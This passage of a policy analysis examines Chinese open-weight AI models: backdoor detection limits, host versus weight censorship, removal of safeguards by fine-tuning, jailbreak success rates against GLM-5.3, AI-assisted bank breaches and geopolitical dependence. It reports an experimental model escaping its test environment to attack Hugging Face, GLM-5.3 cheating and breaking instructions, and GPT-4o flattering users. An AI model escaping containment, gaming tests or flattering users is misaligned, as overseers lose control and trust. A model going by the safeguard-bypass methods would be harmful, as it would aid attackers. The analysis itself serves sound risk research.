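**highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If all 30,250 answers in CrowdStrike's test had been clean, the rate of bad answers would probably be below one in 10,000. But this holds only for prompts like the ones tested, and whoever plants a trigger will choose one that testers are unlikely to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible triggers of ten tokens. No test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a clean result can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

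The same is true of American models and closed ones, though open weights give outsiders more ways to look for a trigger. The difference for a government is how much it trusts the developer. DHS may reasonably trust DeepSeek less than OpenAI even if it has found nothing in the weights.

Model weights are numbers and can't open a network connection. A model that has learned to steal data needs a tool to send it, and the operator can withhold that tool. Code downloaded with the weights could contain ordinary malware, so a careful user inspects or replaces it. Even on a machine with no network access, a coding model could write a flaw into software that the operator later sells.

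### How far further training removes censorship

Anyone with the weights can try to remove the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups have done this with R1, either by fine-tuning the model on factual answers to questions it used to avoid or by finding the parameters most closely associated with censorship and editing or removing them. The groups reported that the model refused far fewer political questions, or none, and kept most of its ability.

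A fall in refusals can overstate the success of either method. A model that once declined to discuss Tiananmen Square might now give the Chinese government's account, which is arguably worse for a reader who doesn't know the subject. A good test would count both refusals and slanted answers, in Chinese and English, on questions not used in training. It would also repeat CrowdStrike's coding tasks, because training a model to answer political questions frankly may not fix the code it writes.

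Results are mixed on whether distillation from a Chinese model passes on its censorship. CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Four AI models from different American companies judged the answers. Albergotti reports that the new model didn't inherit the censorship. For example, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's acknowledged that the state had held people in them.

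Two other results suggest the opposite. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) trained a small Llama model on answers to sensitive questions about China, taking 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers from DeepSeek's own R1 service and the rest from Claude. The more DeepSeek answers they used, the further the new model moved from other models' views, and the change was visible after one pass through the data.

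The training answers may explain the difference. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the training may have included few political answers from which the model could learn censorship. This is a guess, because CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. A company that builds on a Chinese model therefore has to test whether its derivative is censored.

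### Same weights, different answers

The distinction is hardest to apply when a host adds a filter or a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's text). Customers who see a censored answer may blame the model, though another host's copy would have answered.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 on Amazon's Bedrock. They put 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects to both versions and to six other models or chatbots, most of them Western. They then measured how far each answer was in meaning from the others:

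**deviation on a question = average distance from the other seven models' answers**

AI judges also rated the answers for evasion and slant. R1 on DeepSeek's service stood out on both measures, but Amazon's version didn't. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. Much of the unusual behaviour therefore seems to depend on the host, and a customer could avoid it by moving to Amazon.

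Most likely, R1 has some censorship in its weights and DeepSeek's service adds more. When CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, the model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. An average over 100 questions can hide a smaller number of censored answers, and the two studies asked the model to do very different things. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also had no access to DeepSeek's servers, so they couldn't confirm that both services ran identical weights.

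Figures from Quelle and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the host and the weights each contributed to Kimi K3's lower compliance with requests critical of China. When they drew up their list of models on 26 July 2026, Moonshot was K3's only host. Its API blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China with an error message before the model could answer. K3 complied with about 48 of the 200, or 24%. Even if it had complied with all 55 blocked requests, the total would have been 103, or about 52%, compared with 88% for uncontroversial claims. At least 36 points of the 64-point fall must therefore have a cause other than the visible filter.

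That cause may be the weights, but it could also be a less visible part of Moonshot's service, such as a system prompt. Anyone can now check by sending the same 200 requests to a reference copy with no added instructions. Any censorship that remains in the copy's answers comes from the weights, and the rest depends on the host.

Censorship can come from a political instruction in the chat template that a developer publishes with the weights. This risk depends on the host, because the same weights would not show the censorship without the instruction, and a host can delete the instruction without further training. The censorship can still look like part of the model, because it would appear on every host that follows the developer's directions.

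American companies also change answers in this way. Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested Meta's chatbot, which runs on Llama 4, and a copy of Llama 4 on Amazon's cloud with 50 questions about Meta. Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers in nearly every category, but the copy on Amazon's cloud did not.

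## Safeguards and misuse outside the developer's control

A host can add misuse safeguards as easily as political censorship, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without either. How a release affects safety therefore depends partly on which safeguards the developer built into the weights and which it only added outside them.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Trained safeguards are part of the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help breaking into a computer, and some also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Host-applied safeguards are measures the host adds, such as filters on prompts and answers, usage logs, identity checks on new customers and bans for those who break the rules.

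A model asked to attack a server cannot check whether the user owns it. A host may know the customer's name and payment details, and may notice that one account has probed 200 companies in a week. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can trivially disable a filter that sits outside the model. Safeguards trained into the model take more work to remove.

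| Route | Trained safeguards | Filters and logs | Identity checks and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Intact | Whatever the developer applies | Whatever the developer applies |
| Third-party host | Intact, unless the host serves an altered copy | Whatever the host applies | Whatever the host applies |
| Self-hosting on rented servers | Intact until the user removes them | Only what the user installs | The cloud company can check who is renting and end the rental, but may never see a prompt |
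| Local deployment | Intact until the user removes them | Only what the user installs | None |
| Derivative in another company's product | Possibly weaker after fine-tuning | Whatever the product's maker and any host apply | The maker can ban a customer, and the host can cut off the maker |

Hosts differ in how many safeguards they provide. Microsoft's K3 service includes identity checks, while NVIDIA's trial leaves guardrails to the user. A customer who moves from Microsoft's service to NVIDIA's keeps the model's trained refusals but may lose most of the other safeguards.

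It is harder to judge how strictly hosts enforce their rules. A ban on hacking has little effect if the host never looks for hackers. CrowdStrike investigated two sets of attacks in 2026. It identified the models involved from files the attackers had left on open servers, so these discoveries are no evidence that a host's monitoring works.

### What a developer cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

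The developer can publish corrected weights, but they protect only the people who install them. A licence that forbids harmful uses doesn't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, accepts that developers need to be more cautious before releasing a model's weights openly. It wrote guidelines with the safety organisation Concordia AI, set out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework calls open release "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The developer of a closed model can tolerate a somewhat more dangerous model, since its filters and account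 checks will reduce the risk. The framework concludes that developers of open models should treat lower levels of dangerous ability as a warning.

Selling a model through an API before releasing its weights gives outsiders time to test it while the developer can still decide to withhold them. British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but four days is very little time to act on a bad result, and nothing obliged the company to wait for test results.

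Once the weights are out, a careful host can refuse only its own customers. Someone banned by one host can open an account with the next, and Artificial Analysis lists 24 companies that sell Zhipu's GLM-5.3. If each of *n* hosts independently has a probability *q* of spotting and refusing a particular attacker, then

**chance that at least one host serves the attacker = 1 − qⁿ**

If 24 hosts each catch 95% of attackers, an attacker who tries them all has a 71% chance of getting past at least one. If every host catches 99%, the chance is 21%. The real chance is probably higher, because a single host that checks nothing raises it to 100%, and an attacker who can rent a server can run the model without using any of the 24. Careful hosts still deter people who give up after one refusal, and their logs can help the police afterwards.

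### Models with their safeguards removed

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some of the demand for these models is harmless, since a crime novelist or a security tester may also want a model that doesn't refuse their requests. The harm is much clearer for images, where altered open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

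Removing a model's safeguards is cheap compared with training the model. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for the latest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of computing. For other models, the cost can be far less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. Only one person has to do the work, because the altered copy can spread as freely as the original.

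Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the data is ordinary and harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records might therefore sell a product that is less safe than the model it downloaded, and would find out only if it repeated the safety tests.

The same framework argues that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because altering and running them takes a lot of computing and expertise. That barrier holds for someone with only a laptop. But renting a server that can run K3 costs only hundreds of dollars for a few hours, and a small criminal gang could afford a few thousand more.

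Testing a model as released can't show what an altered copy could do, because refusals hide the model's abilities. Some developers therefore run worst-case tests, in which they fine-tune their own model to be as harmful as possible and measure the result. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was perhaps slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

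The conclusion depends on how well the developer simulated an attack. Someone may find a better training method a year later, or connect the model to better tools, and by then the developer can't withdraw the model. A comparison with o3 also doesn't account for the fact that customers could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, while nobody monitors what people do with their own copies of gpt-oss.

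### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals works because the model still has the underlying ability. Developers can try to keep a model from gaining that ability by filtering its training data. For example, they might search the text they have collected for material on making pathogens more dangerous and remove it before training starts.

Filtering training data has produced its best results in biology. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on filtered data, and the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The models were much worse at answering questions about biological threats but no worse at unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than the few dozen examples that can undo a trained refusal. However, the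 filter also removed many harmless documents.

The same experiments showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who already has the right papers less than one who needs the model to provide the information.

Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, so the details of the method seem to matter. Those details are hard to identify because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. It works badly for very narrow topics and for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests.

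Hacking may be the hardest case, since an engineer who repairs software flaws needs much of the knowledge that an attacker needs to exploit them. Consistent with this, when Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of parts of K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell by less than ten points, so it kept much of an ability that could help both programmers and attackers.

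Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data required, and filtering training data appears to do this for biology.

### Marginal risk

An open model can take part in a great deal of crime without causing much of it, because criminals already have other tools. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

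**marginal risk = harm expected after the release − harm expected without it**

Suppose criminals break into 20 hospitals a year using ordinary hacking tools and closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed. The next year, after a new open model is released, they break into 30, using that model every time. The model's marginal risk is the 10 additional break-ins, not all 30. If hospitals then use the same model to find their weak points and prevent 12 of the 30, the total falls to 18, and the release has made hospitals slightly safer than before.

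The result depends a lot on how much help attackers can already get from closed models. Gomes recounts that in 2024, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning programme, so this method is becoming unavailable.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four hacking groups that were active between May and August. They mostly used versions of Anthropic's closed Claude, along with DeepSeek's open models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. One group targeted health-care bodies in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations.

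Those groups evidently would have had AI help even if DeepSeek had never published its weights. But Anthropic can respond to a case like this by banning accounts and tightening its filters for every customer at once. Nobody can do that for downloaded copies of an open model, so the marginal risk of open models may grow over time as closed services fix their weaknesses.

Gomes argues that restricting open models could reduce safety by pushing people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools that nobody audits. This is plausible for an office worker who would have been happy with a monitored service, but much less persuasive for a hacker, who would avoid monitoring under either policy.

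In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet happened, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Their observation covered much weaker models than those that followed. By the autumn of 2026, a developer had released an open-weight model far more capable of attacking computer systems.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it advertised the model's ability to find software flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to the company. GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built from real security problems, but did worse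 than Western models on other security and coding tests.

The most alarming assessment was Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in September. It reported that Zhipu's model was strong at building sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April and described as the first model able to do this. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, but the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place.

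Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its judgement needs outside support. There is plenty of support for its view of the model's ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading models still did better.

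"At least once" is a generous standard, since a model that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth still passes. It is a fair standard for an attacker who can easily try again, but a defender needs more reliability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found in separate tests that the model violated its instructions. A bank that used such a model to look for weak points in its own network would have some reason to worry about which systems it accessed.

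Sources disagree somewhat about how far GLM-5.3 is behind the closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that nobody can now assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, based on a comparison with Mythos Preview, which was five months old. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The exact length of the delay matters less than whether defenders use it to repair their systems, because it protects people only if they do.

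The marginal risk from GLM-5.3 depends on how much it adds to the help criminals can get from closed models in practice, not on how it compares with the best closed model, which they can't freely use for attacks. It adds a good deal if Claude's safeguards are as strong as they were in Fasano and colleagues' tests, but less if other attackers can talk their way past them as easily as CrowdStrike's four groups did. Both findings could be right, because those groups worked mostly before GLM-5.3 came out, and Anthropic may have tested newer safeguards than the ones they faced.

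### The breaches in South Korea

From late September to early October 2026, hackers stole customer data from a series of South Korean banks and other financial companies. On 6 October, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the hacks had affected at least 68,000 people across seven institutions. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies, with data on roughly 100,000 people exposed, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). At some of the banks, the stolen records included customers' incomes and borrowing history.

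South Korean officials said early on that they believed the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program in which AI agents search for security flaws. President Lee Jae Myung said more cautiously that there were signs AI might have played a part in some cases. The officials and Lee were describing suspicions, and they didn't identify a model.

CrowdStrike made the identification in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) explains what the company found on the attacker's servers. One machine ran ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its main model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 for sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In addition, the attacker asked Claude for help finding groups on the messaging app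 Telegram that trade in stolen Korean data. The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. These findings are good evidence that an open-weight model helped carry out a real crime.

How much the AI helped is a matter of judgement. Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team, was asked what the AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, and answered, "All of it." He told Moon that the AI found flaws in websites and used them to reach the databases behind them, which used to take a specialist. He also blamed the banks' poor security. The attacker got in through secondary systems, such as a service where loan brokers check on applications and a system for employees' phones, rather than the main banking systems. Meyers had the attacker's session records, but his company sells protection against attacks like these.

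His account suggests that the AI replaced skill the attacker lacked, and that an experienced hacker could have done the same without it. But several important facts are still missing:

- **Who did it.** One chat pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but the date of birth given in it didn't match the age, and Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reports that CrowdStrike couldn't firmly connect these details to the attacker.
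- **How many victims this attacker had.** CrowdStrike hadn't confirmed a total, so the 16 companies may not all belong to the same campaign.
- **Where the DeepSeek model ran.** Coker names the model that ARTEX used but not its host. If the attacker bought tokens from DeepSeek, that company could have logged the prompts and closed the account, and the published weights would have made no difference. If the attacker ran a private copy, nobody could have done either.

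The House Homeland Security Committee presents the breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, but it relies on public reports for the link to DeepSeek, so it can't settle that last question. The attacker was also already using two closed models, one of them from a company with some of the strictest safeguards. The breaches show that cheap AI can turn a beginner into a competent attacker, but they are much weaker evidence that this attacker needed open weights.

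On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another campaign involving ARTEX, in which a China-linked spying group combined the tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and investigators confirmed that it had operated inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). A known success rate under 5% would be poor for human specialists, but it matters less when software makes most of the attempts. Because the group used DeepSeek alongside another company's model, it is again hard to say how much the open weights added.

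### Whether open models help defenders more

The 235 companies that had signed Microsoft's July 2026 open letter by early August think broad access makes AI safer. According to Willison, who quotes the letter at length, they argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because attackers can still breach it and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many researchers look for problems and develop safeguards.

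The signatories had a recent example in the break-in at Hugging Face. Leading closed models refused to read the attack logs because the logs were full of malicious commands, so Hugging Face's staff used a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face learned this only when OpenAI announced it, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

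This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose operator won't refuse their requests, but not that they have to run the model themselves. A closed developer could have verified Hugging Face's identity and relaxed its filter for that one investigation. OpenMined, which develops technology for sharing data under controlled conditions, proposes verifiable credentials for this kind of check. Anthropic similarly gave chosen defenders access to Mythos Preview through a limited release, and Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

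A weakness of selective access is that someone has to choose which defenders get it. Large companies are likely to be chosen, but a town hospital with one computer technician probably won't be. A team in the middle of an attack may have no time to apply. An open model is immediately available to all of them, but also to the attacker. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit people who are securing their systems.

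Amodei, who has called for mandatory testing before release, doubts that defenders will have the advantage over attackers. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even if everything went well.

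The example is persuasive about biology but doesn't carry over easily to software. The owner of a flawed program can sometimes fix it in a day and send the fix to every user, and the model that finds the flaw may also write the fix. Whoever acts first then has the advantage. Attackers have the advantage when the target is old equipment that nobody updates, or the neglected side systems at the South Korean banks. There may therefore be no general answer to whether openness helps defenders, and the July letter and Amodei's reply can each be right about a different kind of threat.

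The testing Amodei wants can measure what a model is able to do, but not who will use it more effectively. A controlled trial would come closer to answering that. Researchers could give similar groups of beginners an open model with its safeguards removed, a closed model with its safeguards on, or no AI, and compare how far each group gets in a simulated attack. The difference between the first two groups would be a fairly direct estimate of how much the open weights help beginners carry out attacks. A matching trial with small security teams would show how much the weights help with defence.

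Records of when software owners fixed vulnerabilities would help too. Zhipu's 2,436 vulnerabilities count as a benefit to defenders only if the owners fixed them before attackers with the same model found them. Investigators could also record, for each AI-assisted attack, where the model ran and whether anyone had altered it. South Korean police may be able to establish this from the attacker's servers and payment records. If the DeepSeek model ran on an ordinary commercial API, the case will be better evidence of how that host monitors its customers than of the danger of publishing weights.

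## Whether adoption abroad creates dependence on the developer's country

Using a country's technology does not necessarily mean depending on that country. If an American hospital runs the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its own server, the developer, Moonshot, cannot switch the model off.

Dependence requires two things. The supplier has to be able to withhold something the user needs, and switching to another supplier has to be costly. If the supplier can withhold it, then

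**most a cut-off can cost the user = the smaller of the cost of doing without and the cost of switching**

Suppose a hospital saves $2 million a year by using a model, and switching to a rival model would cost it $50,000, including any interruption and any loss from using a worse replacement. Even a supplier that could withdraw the model would gain little by threatening to, because the hospital would switch.

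Popularity is a poor guide to dependence, since millions of people may use a model that each of them could replace in an afternoon. Only a few companies buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those companies depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only one that makes them. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) explains that export restrictions keep Chinese chipmakers from buying these machines. The chipmakers have to use older machines, which waste more chips and raise the cost of each one. A model can also influence opinion without creating dependence, since slanted answers can affect readers who are free to stop using it.

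### What users need after the download

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the fullest argument that open weights still create dependence. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, accepts that a developer loses control of a weight file once someone has downloaded it. But the file is useless without chips, a data centre and people who know how to run it, and the model will fall behind unless the user gets a newer one. Sharma argues that China gives away the weights and builds dependence through everything else users need.

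| What a user of a Chinese open model relies on | Can China or its companies withhold it? | How hard is it to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | No | No replacement needed |
| The next release | Yes | Fairly easy while developers elsewhere publish comparable models |
| Chips | New chips and support, if the user chose Chinese ones | Expensive once the user has bought them |
| Cloud service | Yes, if a Chinese company runs it | Depends on how much else the user keeps there |
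| Trained staff and tools | No, but it can stop training people | Slow, if the skills suit only one family of models or chips |

Sharma argues that China's power comes mainly from being the supplier everyone must return to for the next release. This requires the best Chinese open model to be much better than the best open model from anywhere else, because users who can get something nearly as good from NVIDIA or Google don't have to return. Sharma thinks American developers treat open models as a side project, which would widen the gap.

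Many Chinese developers themselves began by building on Meta's models, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. That didn't tie them to Meta, but a company like Alibaba had the engineers and chips to train a replacement. A ministry in a small country lacks both, so it needs several foreign developers to keep publishing models.

According to Sharma, developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country. Singapore's Sea-Lion, for example, moved from American base models to Alibaba's Qwen for its November 2025 version. A programme that changes its base model can reuse the text it has collected in local languages, but it has to repeat the training and testing. Alibaba has little leverage over a programme that can afford to do this.

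Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" for this reason. A ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is not committed to its current supplier. Dependence could deepen if users build up fine-tuned models, software and trained engineers around Chinese models faster than they can move them to other models. Huawei, for instance, opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar programmes. How much such training ties people to a supplier depends on its content. An engineer who has learned to fine-tune Qwen can apply most of that knowledge to Llama, but one who has learned to program Huawei's chips will find it harder to move to Nvidia's.

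### The comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment

Sharma sees this as a repeat of how Chinese companies sold telecom networks. Chinese state credit let Huawei's customers buy equipment on terms that ordinary competitors couldn't match. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese company, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions there grew more than tenfold in five years, but the country took on more than a decade of repayments and lost bargaining power. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it.

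The United States has found it expensive to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. The work was still unfinished after six years. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state spying through a Huawei backdoor. China's advantage came from the difficulty of replacing the equipment.

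Open-weight AI resembles this. The low initial price attracts countries that can't afford the alternatives, and some of the same companies offer training, cloud services and hardware alongside the model. Governments also accept for similar reasons. Sharma quotes a description of Chinese open models in Malaysia as "something you can control", and Ethiopia chose ZTE partly to keep control of its own network.

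The weights themselves are very different from a telecom network. Replacing Qwen doesn't require replacing equipment on towers, and downloading it for free creates no debt. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model has to repeat that work if it switches, but it can keep the old model running until the new one is ready. Sharma agrees that the comparison with telecom networks fails for the weights, but applies it to the wider system of chips, data centres and financing.

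That part of the comparison also has a problem, because Huawei made the expensive equipment in the telecom networks, but American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, around the end of 2025, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, an assumption McGuire considers very aggressive, their combined computing power would be about 4% of that of Nvidia's output. McGuire also found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

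Chan testified in April 2026 that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services abroad, especially in emerging markets, and that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. This makes the Chinese companies look somewhat stronger, but the chip figure falls between the 500,000 and 1 million chips of that generation in McGuire's two scenarios for the year, so it doesn't overturn the comparison with Nvidia. China can sell the whole package to some countries but can't yet supply most of the world with hardware.

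In 2025 Malaysia announced such a package, DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, and called it sovereign AI. The government retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. Sharma uses the case to show how Chinese a supposedly sovereign system can be, but acknowledges that it also showed Washington's power over Malaysia's choices. The case is stronger evidence of Washington's power. The United States could object to the chips because Malaysia needs good relations with it for many other things, including the supply of American chips. It had no comparable way to remove DeepSeek's weights, which Malaysia could still download and run on Nvidia hardware.

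China's chipmakers are trying to connect the models more closely to Chinese hardware. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unfamiliar number format, which the company said it had designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's next major model running on their products the day it was released in spring 2026.

Sharma thinks this coordination could eventually produce an equivalent of CUDA, the Nvidia software that has made many programmers reluctant to use other chips. But first-day support doesn't create dependence by itself, because a model that runs on eight more makes of chip gives its users more suppliers to choose from. Users could become dependent if DeepSeek's models ran well only on Chinese chips, but Sharma reports that adapting one to American chips takes days. Chan says Huawei's latest Ascend chips are more compatible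 with CUDA so that Chinese developers can switch to them from Nvidia, and software that moves easily in that direction can probably move back.

### American chips and hosts that serve Chinese models

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick draw a quite different conclusion from America's lead in hardware. They argue that it helps China:

1. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers.
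2. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over half of the cloud market.
3. American-owned data centres rent capacity to hosts, which use it to sell Chinese models around the world.
4. This spreads the models faster, which gives China prestige and its developers revenue, and serves Beijing's aim of becoming the leading AI provider, especially for poorer countries.

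The Trump administration wants the United States to dominate both chips and models. According to this argument, its success in exporting chips makes it harder to dominate models.

The first three steps are well supported. The last depends on what customers would do if American hosts refused to offer Chinese models. In a hypothetical group of 100 customers who now use DeepSeek through American hosts, 30 might buy an American model instead, 50 might use DeepSeek's own API, and 20 might run the weights themselves. American hosting would then give DeepSeek 30 users who would otherwise have bought an American model, but it would also keep 50 customers on a service that an American company controls instead of one in China. Nobody has measured these proportions for real customers, so the size of China's gain is unknown.

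The opposing view is that American companies benefit more from the arrangement. If a bank in São Paulo pays Amazon to run DeepSeek's model, Amazon, not DeepSeek, earns the hosting income, handles the bank's prompts and can end the service. By the definition of dependence used here, the bank depends partly on Amazon, and through it on the US government, although it could move the same model to a host in another country.

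These two views differ on what counts as a gain. China's government cites adoption itself. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official listed the 10 billion downloads among the country's achievements in innovation. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of language models from China by March, so the official must have used a much broader definition. Neither number shows how many users China could harm by withholding anything.

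Adoption may also help Chinese developers improve their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The choice of host affects how much the developer learns from this use. DeepSeek can learn from prompts sent to its own API, but it doesn't automatically see those sent to its models hosted by Amazon. It can also learn from derivatives and software fixes that outsiders publish, but so can American developers.

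American gains are also spread unevenly. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American firms increasingly use cheap Chinese models. These models help those firms and Nvidia, but they may take sales from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan points out that American developers still earn far more direct revenue from their models than Chinese developers do. The same sale can therefore please both officials who value prestige and officials who value revenue.

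In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that may increase the role of non-Chinese hosts. It closed a gap that had let Chinese companies remotely use restricted chips in data centres outside China. Chinese developers that relied on this access to serve foreign customers will need another arrangement, and letting a non-Chinese company host the model is one of the easier options.

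### Chinese limits on exporting weights

China could gain real power abroad by stopping its developers from publishing their next models. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that officials had discussed this with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the meetings, which covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* noted that officials stressed any limits might apply only to future models.

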